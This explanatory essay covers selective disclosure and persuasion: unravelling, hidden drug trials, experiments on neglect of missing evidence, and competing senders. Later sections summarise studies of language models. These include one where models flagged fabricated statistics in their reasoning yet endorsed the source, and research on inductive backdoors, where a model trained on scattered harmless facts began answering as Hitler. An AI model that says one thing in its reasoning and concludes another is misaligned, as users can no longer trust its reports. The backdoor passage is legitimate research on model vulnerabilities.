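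The investor does better the more precisely she knows how many arguments to expect, and if she knows the exact number she learns everything. Dziuda concludes that when an adviser is likely to be a persuader, it can be better to consult one who knows less, because the investor has a clearer idea of how much he could be hiding. For example, a newspaper with few reporters may be less able to mislead by omission than a large one.

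Senders can also produce more evidence in private. Companies have to register some clinical trials in advance but can run others later. Merck delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and may then run others that nobody else can see.

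Suppose 20 of every 100 drugs work. A hospital buys three crates of a drug if it is at least two-thirds likely to work, two if it is at least one-third likely to work, and none otherwise. If private trials were impossible, the company's best plan would be a registered trial that comes out positive for all 20 working drugs and for 40 of the 80 useless ones. A third of the drugs with positive results would work, so the hospital would buy two crates of each.

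Now suppose half the companies can run a second trial in private that settles whether the drug works. They publish the result only if the drug works, because they then sell three crates. Of the 60 drugs with a positive first trial, ten now have a published second success. Only ten of the other 50 work (20%), so the hospital buys none of them, and the original plan fails even for companies that ran no second trial. Dai and colleagues prove that in this situation the company gets less in every equilibrium than it would if private trials were impossible.

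If the hospital knew that every company could run exactly one more trial, a company could run a pointless one and publish it to prove that it couldn't have run another. The difficulty arises because the hospital doesn't know how many trials a company can run. It also matters whether the sender has anything to gain from further tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can still do as well as before, because once the judge is ready to convict, no secret test could improve the prosecutor's result.

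Complete suspicion can even restore unravelling. Dai and colleagues show that if there is no limit on the number of possible private trials, there is an equilibrium in which the hospital assumes the worst whenever any doubt remains, so the company settles the question in its first trial. This works only if the company can run such a trial.

### Costs and unknown aims

It matters less if the third premise is false. Suppose every restaurant has a certificate, with quality again between 0 and 1, but displaying it costs as much as losing 0.1 in estimated quality. A restaurant at the cut-off *t* does equally well by showing its certificate, which gets it *t* − 0.1, or hiding it, which gets it *t*/2, so *t* is 0.2. Restaurants below 0.2 stay silent, and diners estimate their quality at 0.1, which is never wrong by more than 0.1. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) describes a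 case in which a small enough fee does not reduce disclosure at all.

A disclosure cost can even help the learner if the sender has yet to gather the evidence. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, study a sender who decides what to investigate and can pay a third party to certify the result. They find that the learner prefers costly certification to free certification. If the sender already had its evidence, the learner would prefer free certification.

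Uncertainty about the sender's aim can stop unravelling altogether. Suppose an official knows that every homeowner has a verifiable valuation of their house, on a scale of 1 to 5, and can disclose it for free. Half of the owners want to sell and would like him to believe the valuation is high. The other half want a lower property tax bill and would like him to believe it is low. He cannot tell which owners are which. If he assumes a 3 whenever an owner says nothing, the sellers hide a 1 or a 2 and the others hide a 4 or a 5. The hidden valuations average 3, so his assumption is right on average and nobody has any reason to change.

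Dziuda's investor can be in the same position if the adviser may earn commission from either of two funds. If he gives many arguments for one fund, she can work out which way he might be biased, because an adviser biased towards the other fund would not have revealed so many. But if he gives only a few arguments for each, she cannot tell which fund's arguments he might be hiding, and she should ignore his report.

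### When a selection beats a random sample

A sophisticated learner sometimes gains from selection. In the *agrégation*, a French competitive examination for teachers, candidates draw two subjects at random and choose the one that lets them best show their knowledge. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that whether the examiners would learn more by choosing the subject at random depends on how luck is distributed.

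Suppose a student's mark on any question is her true ability plus an error that follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. She looks at ten questions and answers only the one on which she would do best. On average, her mark will be 1.54 above her ability, but the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.59. An examiner who knows that she chose from ten can subtract 1.54 and estimate her ability nearly as accurately as if he had averaged her marks on three random questions. His estimate would be more accurate if he saw her answers to all ten.

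Letting the student choose makes the mark more informative when errors follow a normal distribution, because very large errors are rare and the luckiest of ten is nearly always lucky by a similar amount. Under an exponential distribution, large positive errors are more common, so the best of ten might be slightly or extremely lucky. The standard deviation is 1 for a single error and 1.24 for the best of ten, so letting the student choose makes the mark less informative. Selection makes no difference under the Gumbel distribution. It helps when the upper tail is thinner than Gumbel's and harms when it is thicker.

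A regulator may also learn more from a medical trial if the researcher gives the new treatment to the patients who would have done best anyway than if the researcher chooses patients at random. Di Tillio and colleagues show that this can happen, provided that the treatment helps every patient equally and the regulator knows how healthy patients generally are and how many the researcher chose from.

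These are demanding conditions. The learner must know that selection took place and be able to correct for it, and the sender must show a fixed number of results. An examiner who did not realise that the student had chosen her question would overrate her by 1.54 on average. If he was unsure whether she chose from one question or ten, he would not know how much to subtract. The type of selection also matters, because an evaluator who sees only results above a fixed threshold learns less than he would from a random sample, even when the errors are normal.

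The benefit also depends on the fifth premise, that the learner is sophisticated. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier version of this theory. Participants playing researchers selected their samples as predicted, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from the predictions.

### The price of suspicion

Suspicion also harms senders who have hidden nothing. Diners who reason perfectly give an estimate of 0.414 for a restaurant of quality 0.9 that the inspectors never visited. When an honest adviser's fund has ten arguments for it and one against, Dziuda's investor estimates 60%, although the true figure is 91%. If she needs 70% before she will buy, she turns down a good fund, which Dziuda calls a "skeptic mistake". Both she and the adviser would have been better off if she had believed him.

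If the company in the earlier drug example really ran only four trials, the learner who stayed at about 50% made the same mistake. A learner who ignores every interested source makes this mistake whenever such a source tells the whole truth.

Weak evidence for a claim can even be a reason to believe it less. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of informal notes on Gwern Branwen's website, includes an example worked out in an online chat. Suppose arguments can be scored for quality, and the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging 1.05 for true claims and 0.95 for false ones. A speaker presents four arguments scoring 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are better than the average for a true claim, and a naive listener who starts at even odds should become about 70% confident that the claim is true.

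If the listener knows that these are the best four of ten arguments, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 and confidence should fall to about 29%, because ten arguments for a true claim would probably have included some better ones. If they are the best four of six, the ratio is 1.29 and confidence should rise to about 56%.

So a half-hearted defence can leave a sophisticated listener further from a true claim than no defence at all. But the listener also has to know how good the speaker is at finding and choosing arguments. In the same chat, Branwen asked what would happen if the speaker was biased towards giving only bad arguments. This suggests that an opponent could exploit sophisticated learners by posing as a supporter of a true claim and defending it badly. A listener who took the bad arguments for the best available would move away from the truth.

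In all these cases the learner needs to know something about the sender that it cannot work out from the evidence the sender chose to show. Suppose the town published a list of the restaurants its inspectors had visited, without their grades. Diners could then assume the worst about any listed restaurant with no certificate in its window, and unravelling would make the inspected restaurants show their certificates. The uninspected restaurants would also benefit, because diners would raise their estimate of them from 0.414 to 0.5. The list has to come from someone with no reason to leave names off it, such as the inspectors, or from rival restaurants that know where the inspectors have been.

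## Whether people and language models correct for missing evidence

A list of inspected restaurants would only help diners who used it. They would have to notice that a restaurant's window has no certificate, and then work out what the missing certificate probably says. A learner can fail at either step. A reminder may be enough for someone who overlooked that evidence was missing, but it won't help someone who noticed and could not work out what that meant.

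### Evidence that is not on the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested both steps with a computer as the sender, so participants had no hidden motives to worry about. The computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants at the University of Bonn earned money for estimating the average of the six. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the other numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. It hid the rest. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

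In one task, they saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. Anyone who had guessed "above 100" could tell that the two missing numbers were each 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would answer 130. The 74 participants in this version answered 119 on average. Another 38 people saw the same four numbers with a 70 in place of each missing one, and they answered 110 on average.

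Enke describes each estimate as a mixture of the two methods:

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct answer + χ × average of the visible numbers.

Here χ measures neglect of the missing numbers, from 0 for someone who corrects for them fully to 1 for someone who ignores them. It averaged 0.49 over all eight tasks.

Few participants were close to that average. Across this version and two similar ones, about half the participants used a recognisable method consistently, and 87% of those either corrected fully or did not correct at all. The other half varied from task to task, though their answers also leaned towards the visible numbers.

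Most people could do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke asked for the likely average of ten numbers that were all above 100 or all below 100, almost 80% answered correctly. He then ran several more versions of the experiment, with 72 to 75 people in each, to find out why so many people had not used this knowledge.

In one experiment, the computer hid four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants only had to count each missing number as 100. Many still averaged the numbers on the screen, so difficulty in reasoning about selection cannot fully explain the error.

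In another comparison, the correction was equally easy for everyone, but the rest of the arithmetic was harder for some. For people who had guessed high, every missing number was 70. Some of them saw high numbers that were all 130, while others saw awkward ones such as 104, 128 and 136. Neglect was roughly 0.3 lower with the easy numbers. Enke's explanation is that people who are busy calculating have less attention left for what is missing.

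The most direct test added a hint, on the screen and in the instructions, to pay attention to the draws the computer was not showing. The hint contained no new information, but it reduced average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Many people had evidently not thought of the missing draws at all. Some neglect remained, so others probably struggled to correct for them. Enke warns that correcting for selection is likely to be much harder outside the laboratory.

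Another 75 people first got feedback on six extra tasks, learning the true average and what their estimate would have earned them. They still neglected the missing numbers as much as everyone else.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, also found strong neglect of missing evidence without a strategic sender. Their participants played an investment game in which they could learn from other people's outcomes. These outcomes tend to look better than a typical project's because people avoid investing in projects that look bad. The error was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because they rejected more of the bad projects.

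### Silence and selected evidence

Nothing on Enke's screen showed that a number was missing, but silence from a person who could have spoken should be easier to notice. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, though silence would have gained them nothing if unravelling had worked. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations of receivers' behaviour were accurate on average.

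Senders can also overestimate how suspicious receivers will be. In the experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, some senders had one attribute to disclose and others had two. A sender who shows one attribute and hides the other draws attention to the hidden one. Senders with two attributes therefore expected receivers to be more suspicious and disclosed more bad news. Receivers did not become more suspicious, but the extra disclosure left them better informed.

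A sender with plenty of evidence can usually show the best of it instead of staying silent. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tactics in an experiment with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. B was slightly more common in the red urn, C was slightly more common in the yellow urn, and D was much more common in the yellow urn. The sender knew the urn's colour, saw some balls drawn from it and chose which to show. The receiver then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when this estimate was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

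Suppose the receiver sees a single A. If the sender had only one ball, the probability that the urn is red is 45/(45 + 10), or 82%. If the sender had 50 balls and always shows the best one, the A is almost no evidence of the urn's color, because 50 balls from even a yellow urn would include at least one A 99.5% of the time. The receiver should then stay at about 50%. The receivers' average answers were 82% with one ball and 64% with 50.

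Some senders did not select so ruthlessly, so the receivers were less gullible than 64% suggests at first sight. A minority showed good balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, even though this cost them money. In the version with three balls chosen from 50, about 17% of senders did this, and they earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who showed their best balls. Farina and colleagues call them "deception averse". Because of their restraint, a good ball was more trustworthy than the theory predicts.

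Receivers who saw one ball chosen from 50 were about 10 percentage points too optimistic, even allowing for how senders actually behaved. They adjusted in the right direction, but only by about two-thirds as much as they should have. For messages that looked equally good, their answers were 17 points lower when the sender had 50 balls than when it had one, while the best response would have been 26 points lower. When senders could show three balls, receivers' answers were 28 points lower and should have been 43 points lower.

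When the sender showed nothing, receivers overestimated the chance of red by a similar amount, 10 to 15 points. But senders with 10 or 50 balls almost never stayed silent, because they nearly always had something good to show. Selection therefore caused more error overall.

The students' partial correction could come from a mixture of people who correct fully and people who take everything at face value, as it did in Enke's experiment. Farina and colleagues show that such a mixture would produce the same pattern of errors. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) assumes that receivers make no correction at all, to make its theoretical model easier to analyse, but accepts that receivers in experiments are somewhat sceptical, though not sceptical enough. The policymakers simulated by Weatherall and colleagues also made no correction, so they were probably easier to fool than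 a comparable group of real people.

Experience may help if it reveals what the sender left out. After every round, Farina and colleagues told receivers the urn's colour and showed them every ball the sender could have shown. In many versions of the game, receivers grew more sceptical over the 30 rounds, and senders grew more selective. Enke's participants learned the true average but did not see the missing numbers, so they could tell they had been wrong but not why. This might explain why feedback did not help them, though the experiments also differ in other ways. Doctors reading about a drug seldom get either kind of feedback.

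Receivers also learned more when the sender could show more of its evidence, but only if the sender did not have too much to choose from. With 10 balls available, raising the limit from one ball to three increased the correlation between receivers' answers and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.) With 50 balls available, the same change made no significant difference.

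### Unreviewed films and hidden grades

Film studios sometimes release a film without letting critics see it first. These films tend to be poor, so a lack of reviews should put people off. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied films widely released in the United States between 2000 and 2009, and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10% to 30% higher box-office revenue, after allowing for quality and other differences. This suggests that some filmgoers did not treat missing reviews as a warning. But studios choose which films to withhold, and they may choose ones that would have sold well anyway, such as those with a loyal audience that ignores critics.

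Farina and colleagues mention two field studies, of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene cards, in which businesses concealed more than the theory of unravelling predicts. They also cite evidence that investment companies selectively advertise their better-performing funds. Firms would have less reason to do either if their customers were fully sophisticated. These studies are weaker evidence about customers than the experiments are, because a business may stay silent for other reasons, such as the cost of disclosure.

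### How a vigilant listener reasons

Psychologists use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ability to judge how far to trust what others say. *Under the Influence* (2026), a paper about vigilance in AI agents, cites research showing that people are good at tracking how accurate their informants are, and that children develop this skill early. But tracking accuracy does little to protect a listener from a source that misleads by omission and says only true things, so the listener also has to consider what else the source could have said.

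*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian model of a listener who corrects for missing evidence. In its example, an investigator paid by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

For example, suppose an investigator tests a drug on ten patients, and two, five or eight of them improve, with each outcome equally likely. He can truthfully say "some improved" in every case, but "most improved" only if eight did, and "most did not improve" only if two did. A helpful investigator uses one of the more precise statements when he can, so he says "some improved" only if five did. An investigator who wants to sell the drug says it if either two or five did.

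A credulous listener assumes that the investigator is trying to be informative, and concludes from "some improved" that five patients did. A vigilant listener might think he is equally likely to be helpful or selling. He would then be certain to say "some improved" if five patients did, but only half as likely to say it if two did. The odds are 2 to 1 in favour of five, so the vigilant listener's estimate is

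(2/3) × 5 + (1/3) × 2 = 4.

If the investigator is trying to sell the treatment and only two patients improved, the vigilant listener is closer to the truth. If he is trying to inform and five improved, the credulous listener is right immediately, while the vigilant one needs more evidence to reach the same conclusion.

Fang and colleagues found the same trade-off in their model. Credulous listeners learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were very easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners learned more slowly but recovered the truth more accurately, even from speakers who cared only about persuasion. Suppose, for example, that the selling investigator reports many more trials of the same drug. If the drug were good, he would soon have a chance to say "most improved". If he only ever says "some improved", the vigilant listener can infer that "most improved" was never true.

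This shows that vigilance can work, but it doesn't show that people are vigilant. The vigilant listener always thinks of the statements the speaker avoided, whereas many of Enke's participants did not think of the missing numbers until he reminded them.

A listener should also consider the speaker's motives. In the model that Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) present in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, a speaker chooses what to say by weighing the listener's benefit against their own:

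joint reward = λ × listener's benefit + (1 − λ) × speaker's benefit.

Benevolence, written λ (lambda), runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. Suppose a bad product would cost the buyer 10 and earn the speaker a commission of 5. For a salesman with a λ of 0.2, the joint reward from recommending it is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2, so he has reason to do so. For a friend with a λ of 0.8, the joint reward is −7. The friend's recommendation is therefore good evidence that a product is not bad, while the salesman would probably recommend even a bad one.

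### Whether language models discount a motive

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, used this model as a standard for judging AI systems. They began with a simpler test, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. Each system then saw either another player's advice or that player's real answer, which it had "spied", and could revise its own estimate. Both systems moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. They also gave more weight to the other player's number when cooperating with that player than when competing.

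The researchers next described people recommending a financial product, a property or a medical treatment. They varied the recommender's closeness to the listener and the payment for the recommendation. Language models rated how trustworthy each recommender was, how attractive the payment was and how good the recommended option was. The researchers then checked whether the rating of the option followed from the other two, as it should under the rational model.

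Finally, they repeated the check with 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, after removing brand and product names. The table shows how closely three models' ratings matched the rational model's predictions. The ranges cover different wordings of the request.

| | Short scenarios, average correlation | Real sponsorships | Real sponsorships, with a reminder about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
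| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The models allowed for motives well in short scenarios that stated who was paying whom, but hardly at all when the same information was inside a real advertisement. A reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped, as Enke's hint had helped people, but the models still did far worse than in the short scenarios. With the reminder, they generally did better on the shortest quarter of the transcripts than on the longest quarter, which suggests that the extra material distracted them.

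More step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help. In the short scenarios, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini scored about 0.7, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.33. R1 did well when choosing for itself (0.79) but showed no sensitivity to motives when advising a user (−0.14), which is what assistants usually do.

These scores measure whether a model's opinions are consistent with one another, not whether it judged the products correctly. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better. More importantly, a model could discount a sponsor's claims without working out what the sponsor omitted. For example, it could lower its rating of every advertised product by the same amount without inferring anything from a mattress advertisement that never mentions the price.

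Other tests come closer to omission, though none directly measures correction for missing evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) gave language models only part of the relevant evidence, and their confidence rose slightly. That rise is reasonable if nobody chose which part they saw. The test included no sender with a motive, so it cannot show whether the models would have been more cautious if someone had deliberately selected the evidence.

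In *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), models read complete detective-style stories and decided which evidence mattered. They tended to pick obvious grounds for suspicion and overlook less obvious evidence that cleared someone. This pilot used only two stories, so it is weak evidence about models in general. If the pattern holds, a sender could sometimes bury an awkward fact in a long document instead of omitting it, with much the same effect on a model.

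A model can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports more than a million trials with six models. The models reliably spotted fabricated statistics when examining them in isolation, but treated the same kind of statistics as valid when combining several sources. Some flagged the fabrication in their reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. These trials tested false evidence, not missing evidence, but they suggest that prompting a model to notice an omission may not be enough to change its conclusion.

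### Facts removed from training data

Whoever chooses a model's training documents is also a sender. If they remove every document that states a particular fact, can the model infer that fact from the rest?

An early experiment suggested that language models can sometimes infer a fact that no single training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues further trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated patterns.

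Later work found a similar effect with scattered facts about a person. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on answers that matched details of Hitler's life. Each answer was harmless and too general to identify him on its own. The model began to answer other questions as Hitler. It had combined facts that a censor checking documents one at a time would probably have allowed.

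Removing a whole subject seems to work much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models learned little about dangerous biology when material on it was filtered out of their training text. They could still use such information if it was supplied in a prompt.

These results are compatible because the remaining evidence differed. Distances to a few known cities are enough to locate an unnamed one, and the model had already learned where Paris was, so it only had to connect the unnamed city to Paris. Much of biology, by contrast, consists of experimental results that nobody could deduce from the remaining texts.

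Inferring missing information does not require recognizing that someone removed it. Treutlein's model could identify the city without inferring why the documents never named it, and a model with little knowledge of a subject may be unable to distinguish removed material from material that was never written.

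## Why rival senders might expose what each one omits

In the running example, a drug company published its four favourable trials and hid the six unfavourable ones, which left a naive learner about 90% sure that the drug works. If a competitor finds and publishes the six hidden trials, the naive learner's confidence drops to 13% just from reading what both companies published. A sophisticated learner had to work out that figure from the company's silence.

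If the competitor finds only three of the six, the naive learner's odds of 9.4 to 1 halve three times, to

9.4 / 8 ≈ 1.17,

which is a probability of 54%, so the naive learner still thinks the drug is more likely than not to work. Three trials are more than enough for the sophisticated learner who could not tell whether the company had run four trials or ten. Even one unfavourable trial would prove that it ran more than four, and therefore ten. Since the company shows all its favourable results, this learner can infer that the other six went badly, and its estimate falls from 50% to 13%.

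### When someone gains from every truth

The idea that competition brings out the truth has a long history in law and politics. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, point out that it has motivated press freedom, rules on media ownership and adversarial courts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined it for senders with verifiable evidence. Their best-known result is that if, whatever the truth is, some sender wants the learner to know it, then everything comes out in the only equilibrium. The argument has three premises:

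1. Whatever the truth is, some sender gains if the learner knows it.
2. That sender has evidence that proves it.
3. The learner receives this evidence and takes it into account.

Suppose all three conditions hold but the learner ends up with a false belief. Some sender could then do better by showing its evidence, so the senders are not in equilibrium.

Suppose a restaurant and its rival across the street both have a copy of the restaurant's hygiene certificate. The rival gains by showing it to diners if they think the grade is higher than it is, and the restaurant gains by showing it if they think the grade is lower, so one of them will correct any mistake. Diners don't have to be suspicious of an empty window or know what either restaurant wants, as they did when they relied on unravelling alone.

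Milgrom and Roberts conclude that a sophisticated learner who is well informed about the subject and the senders' aims may not need competition between senders. For other learners, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that two opposed senders who each have their own evidence always give the learner more information than it would get from seeing one such piece of evidence directly.

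The senders must oppose each other, not just the learner. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) proves that a single sender whose interests are exactly opposed to the learner's reveals nothing. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that when there are several senders and one's gain is another's loss, most preferences lead to full revelation.

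The prosecutor got 60 convictions by grouping 30 innocent defendants with 30 guilty ones. A defence lawyer who could order his own tests would separate the innocent from the guilty, because otherwise the judge would convict all 60. If the defence lawyer instead mixed some guilty defendants into a group that the judge was going to acquit, the prosecutor would separate them. No mixed group would remain, so the judge would learn who is guilty.

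### When an extra sender cannot reduce information

The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could both investigate the same defendants. But an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica shows that competition can leave learners worse informed when each sender can investigate only its own affairs.

Two companies each sell a drug that works well for 20% of patients. Half of all patients always buy whichever drug seems better. The other half do so only if that drug is more than 50% likely to work well for them. Each company can offer a free test that shows patients whether its own drug would work well for them. The table shows the share of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2, in that order.

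| | Company 2 offers no test | Company 2 offers its test |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 offers no test | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 offers its test | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by not offering a test, whatever its rival does. If it offered one, 80% of patients would learn that its drug is not for them, and those among them who always buy something would buy from the rival. So neither company offers a test, although both would sell more if both did. Patients would therefore be better informed if the companies colluded.

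The outcome changes if each company can test for the other's drug. Company 1 could then raise its share from 25% to 40% by revealing which patients company 2's drug will not work for, and company 2 could do the same. Having more companies can also increase disclosure, even if each can speak only for itself. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) presents a model in which each sender discloses more about its own proposal as the number of senders grows, and approaches full disclosure as the number becomes very large.

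Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the condition that rules out the two-drug problem. They call a situation "Blackwell-connected" if, whatever the other senders reveal, each sender can alone produce any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. When this condition holds, collusion can never produce a more informative outcome than competition, whatever the senders want. When it fails, collusion would inform the learner better for some sender preferences.

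The proof that the condition is enough is short. Suppose the senders would reveal more by colluding than by competing. At least one of them must prefer the collusive outcome, or they would not have chosen it together. Under the condition, that sender could bring the outcome about alone, so it would already have done so while competing, which contradicts the assumption.

If all the senders can run the same investigations, the same condition ensures that adding a sender cannot make the least informative equilibria less informative. The condition requires more than the ability to reveal everything, because a company that must publish either its whole archive or nothing may stay silent even when it would like the public to see two more trials.

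In this model the senders choose their investigations before they know the results, and the results are public. Li and Norman (2018), in *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, examine three further assumptions behind the claim that extra senders never hurt the learner. Senders can relate their investigations to each other's in any way, for example by retesting the same patients. They all act at the same time, and they do not choose their investigations at random. For each assumption, Li and Norman give an example in which it fails and an extra sender leaves the learner with less information.

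Randomness matters because a sender who cannot predict what its rival will reveal cannot add exactly the right amount. The order of disclosure also matters, since one revelation can provoke another. Suppose company A could reveal that company B's drug causes headaches, and B could reveal that both drugs damage the liver. B keeps quiet about the liver while its drug sells well, but it would have nothing left to lose if A took away its customers by mentioning the headaches. A therefore says nothing, and patients learn about neither problem. Li and Norman (2019) find in *Sequential Persuasion* that senders who take turns never produce a more informative equilibrium than senders who act at once, and always produce a less informative one when there are only two possible states of the world. However, adding a sender who goes first cannot reduce information.

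### Shared secrets

Companies A and B compete for patients, but both benefit from hiding the liver damage. Cigarette makers similarly competed for smokers, but none of them gained from convincing people that smoking causes cancer. When all the senders want to hide the same fact, Milgrom and Roberts' first premise is false, and adding more senders with that same interest doesn't help.

Game theory can make this problem look smaller than it is, because full disclosure can be an equilibrium even when both companies dislike it. If both publish everything, neither can undo the disclosure by withdrawing its own report. In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) doubt that such equilibria are convincing, because they go against the senders' interests. In their analysis, repeatedly ruling out strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse leaves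 only the senders' favourite equilibrium.

Senders may also withhold information that they all want the public to have. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, several firms want the public to know two facts, but would rather it knew neither fact than only one. If each firm can reveal only one fact, all may stay silent because each expects the others to. A single firm that could reveal both would do so.

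### Rivals who stop looking

The competitor in the drug example had to find the hidden trials before it could publish them, and searching costs money. Suppose exposing the trials is worth 10 to a patients' group, while a search costs 6 and succeeds 80% of the time. A single group will search, since its expected benefit of 0.8 × 10 = 8 exceeds the cost of 6.

Now suppose there are two such groups, and each benefits fully if the other finds the trials. If both expect the other to search with a probability of about 31%, each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other will find them. Its own search is then worth

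0.8 × 0.75 × 10 = 6,

which is exactly what it costs, so neither group has a reason to search more often. The chance that at least one of them finds the trials is 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. A second group has nearly halved the chance of exposure. (They could get back to 80% by agreeing which of them will search.) Gentzkow and Kamenica describe this as a classic public goods problem and exclude it from their own model by making investigations free.

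Kartik, Lee and Suen show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that people expect good evidence to bring others closer to their own view, which helps explain when senders rely on each other's evidence. If Anne thinks a claim is less likely than Bob does, she expects better evidence to lower his estimate by more, on average, than weaker evidence would.

This can make a sender reveal either less or more. A company with a favourable trial may expect a rival's evidence to convince doctors anyway, and decide that publishing the trial is not worth the cost. A company with a bad trial may expect the rival's evidence to lower doctors' opinion of the drug even if the trial stays hidden, so it has less reason to hide the trial if doing so is costly or risky.

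Opposed advocates can be good at gathering evidence if someone pays them to do it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica report, Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that a decision-maker who cannot observe how hard people search, and can base their pay only on the final decision, does better with two opposed advocates than with one neutral investigator. The advocates either find more evidence or cost less to employ.

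### Audiences that hear only one side

Evidence does not help a learner who never sees it. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer argued that news outlets slant their reports towards what their audiences want, so competition can give each audience its own slant. A person who reads all the outlets may still learn the truth.

Suppose one newspaper serves readers who like the drug and reports its four favourable trials, while another serves sceptics and reports the six unfavourable ones. Naive readers of the first paper will be 90% sure the drug works, and naive readers of the second about 1.5% sure. Anyone who reads both will reach the correct figure of 13%. All ten trials are public, but most readers are still badly wrong. Reading both papers would not reveal a fact that neither audience wants to hear.

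Competing for an audience can also make news less thorough. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model of two news outlets, each can publish at once, using public information, or take time to check the facts. Good reporters check faster, so an outlet that checks reveals how good its reporters are, and only a quarter of outlets have good ones. If one outlet checks and the other rushes, then three times out of four readers will later prefer the outlet that rushed. Both therefore rush unless they care enough about accurate public information, even though they would choose to check if they decided together.

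Readers may also miss evidence because there is too much else to read. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no sender can drown out the others. Suppose instead that the drug company issues ten press releases about each of its four favourable trials, while its competitor publishes one report on each of the six unfavourable ones. A doctor who reads ten of these 46 documents at random will see an average of 1.3 of the competitor's reports, and about one doctor in five will see none.

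### Competing AI assistants

Companies that build AI assistants may also want to influence their users. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a user who consults several such assistants can do as well as she would with a single assistant that fully shares her interests. In their model, each provider first commits to a rule for how its assistant converses, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user knows these rules, talks to the assistants, and then chooses an action.

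None of the providers has to share the user's interests, but some weighted average of their interests must come close. Write *u* for what the user gains from an outcome, and U₁, U₂ and so on for what each provider gains. There must be weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|*w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + … + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. The number ε (epsilon) measures how far the best average falls short of the user's interests. Mathematicians say that the user's interests then lie approximately in the convex hull of the providers' interests. This is a stricter condition than lying in their span, which would allow negative weights. With negative weights, one provider that wanted the exact opposite of what the user wants would satisfy the condition, yet by Kazıklı and colleagues' result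 it would reveal nothing.

The main theorem also assumes that a fully aligned assistant could teach the user which action is best. If so, in every equilibrium her expected gain is at most 2ε lower than it would be with that assistant.

Suppose the assistants are leaving out something important. Any provider could switch to the honest rule that an aligned assistant would use, and the user would then choose the best action, whichever provider had switched. Because the providers' interests average out to roughly the user's, their weighted average gain from the switch is within 2ε of her gain. If she would gain more than 2ε, at least one provider would gain too, and that provider would switch.

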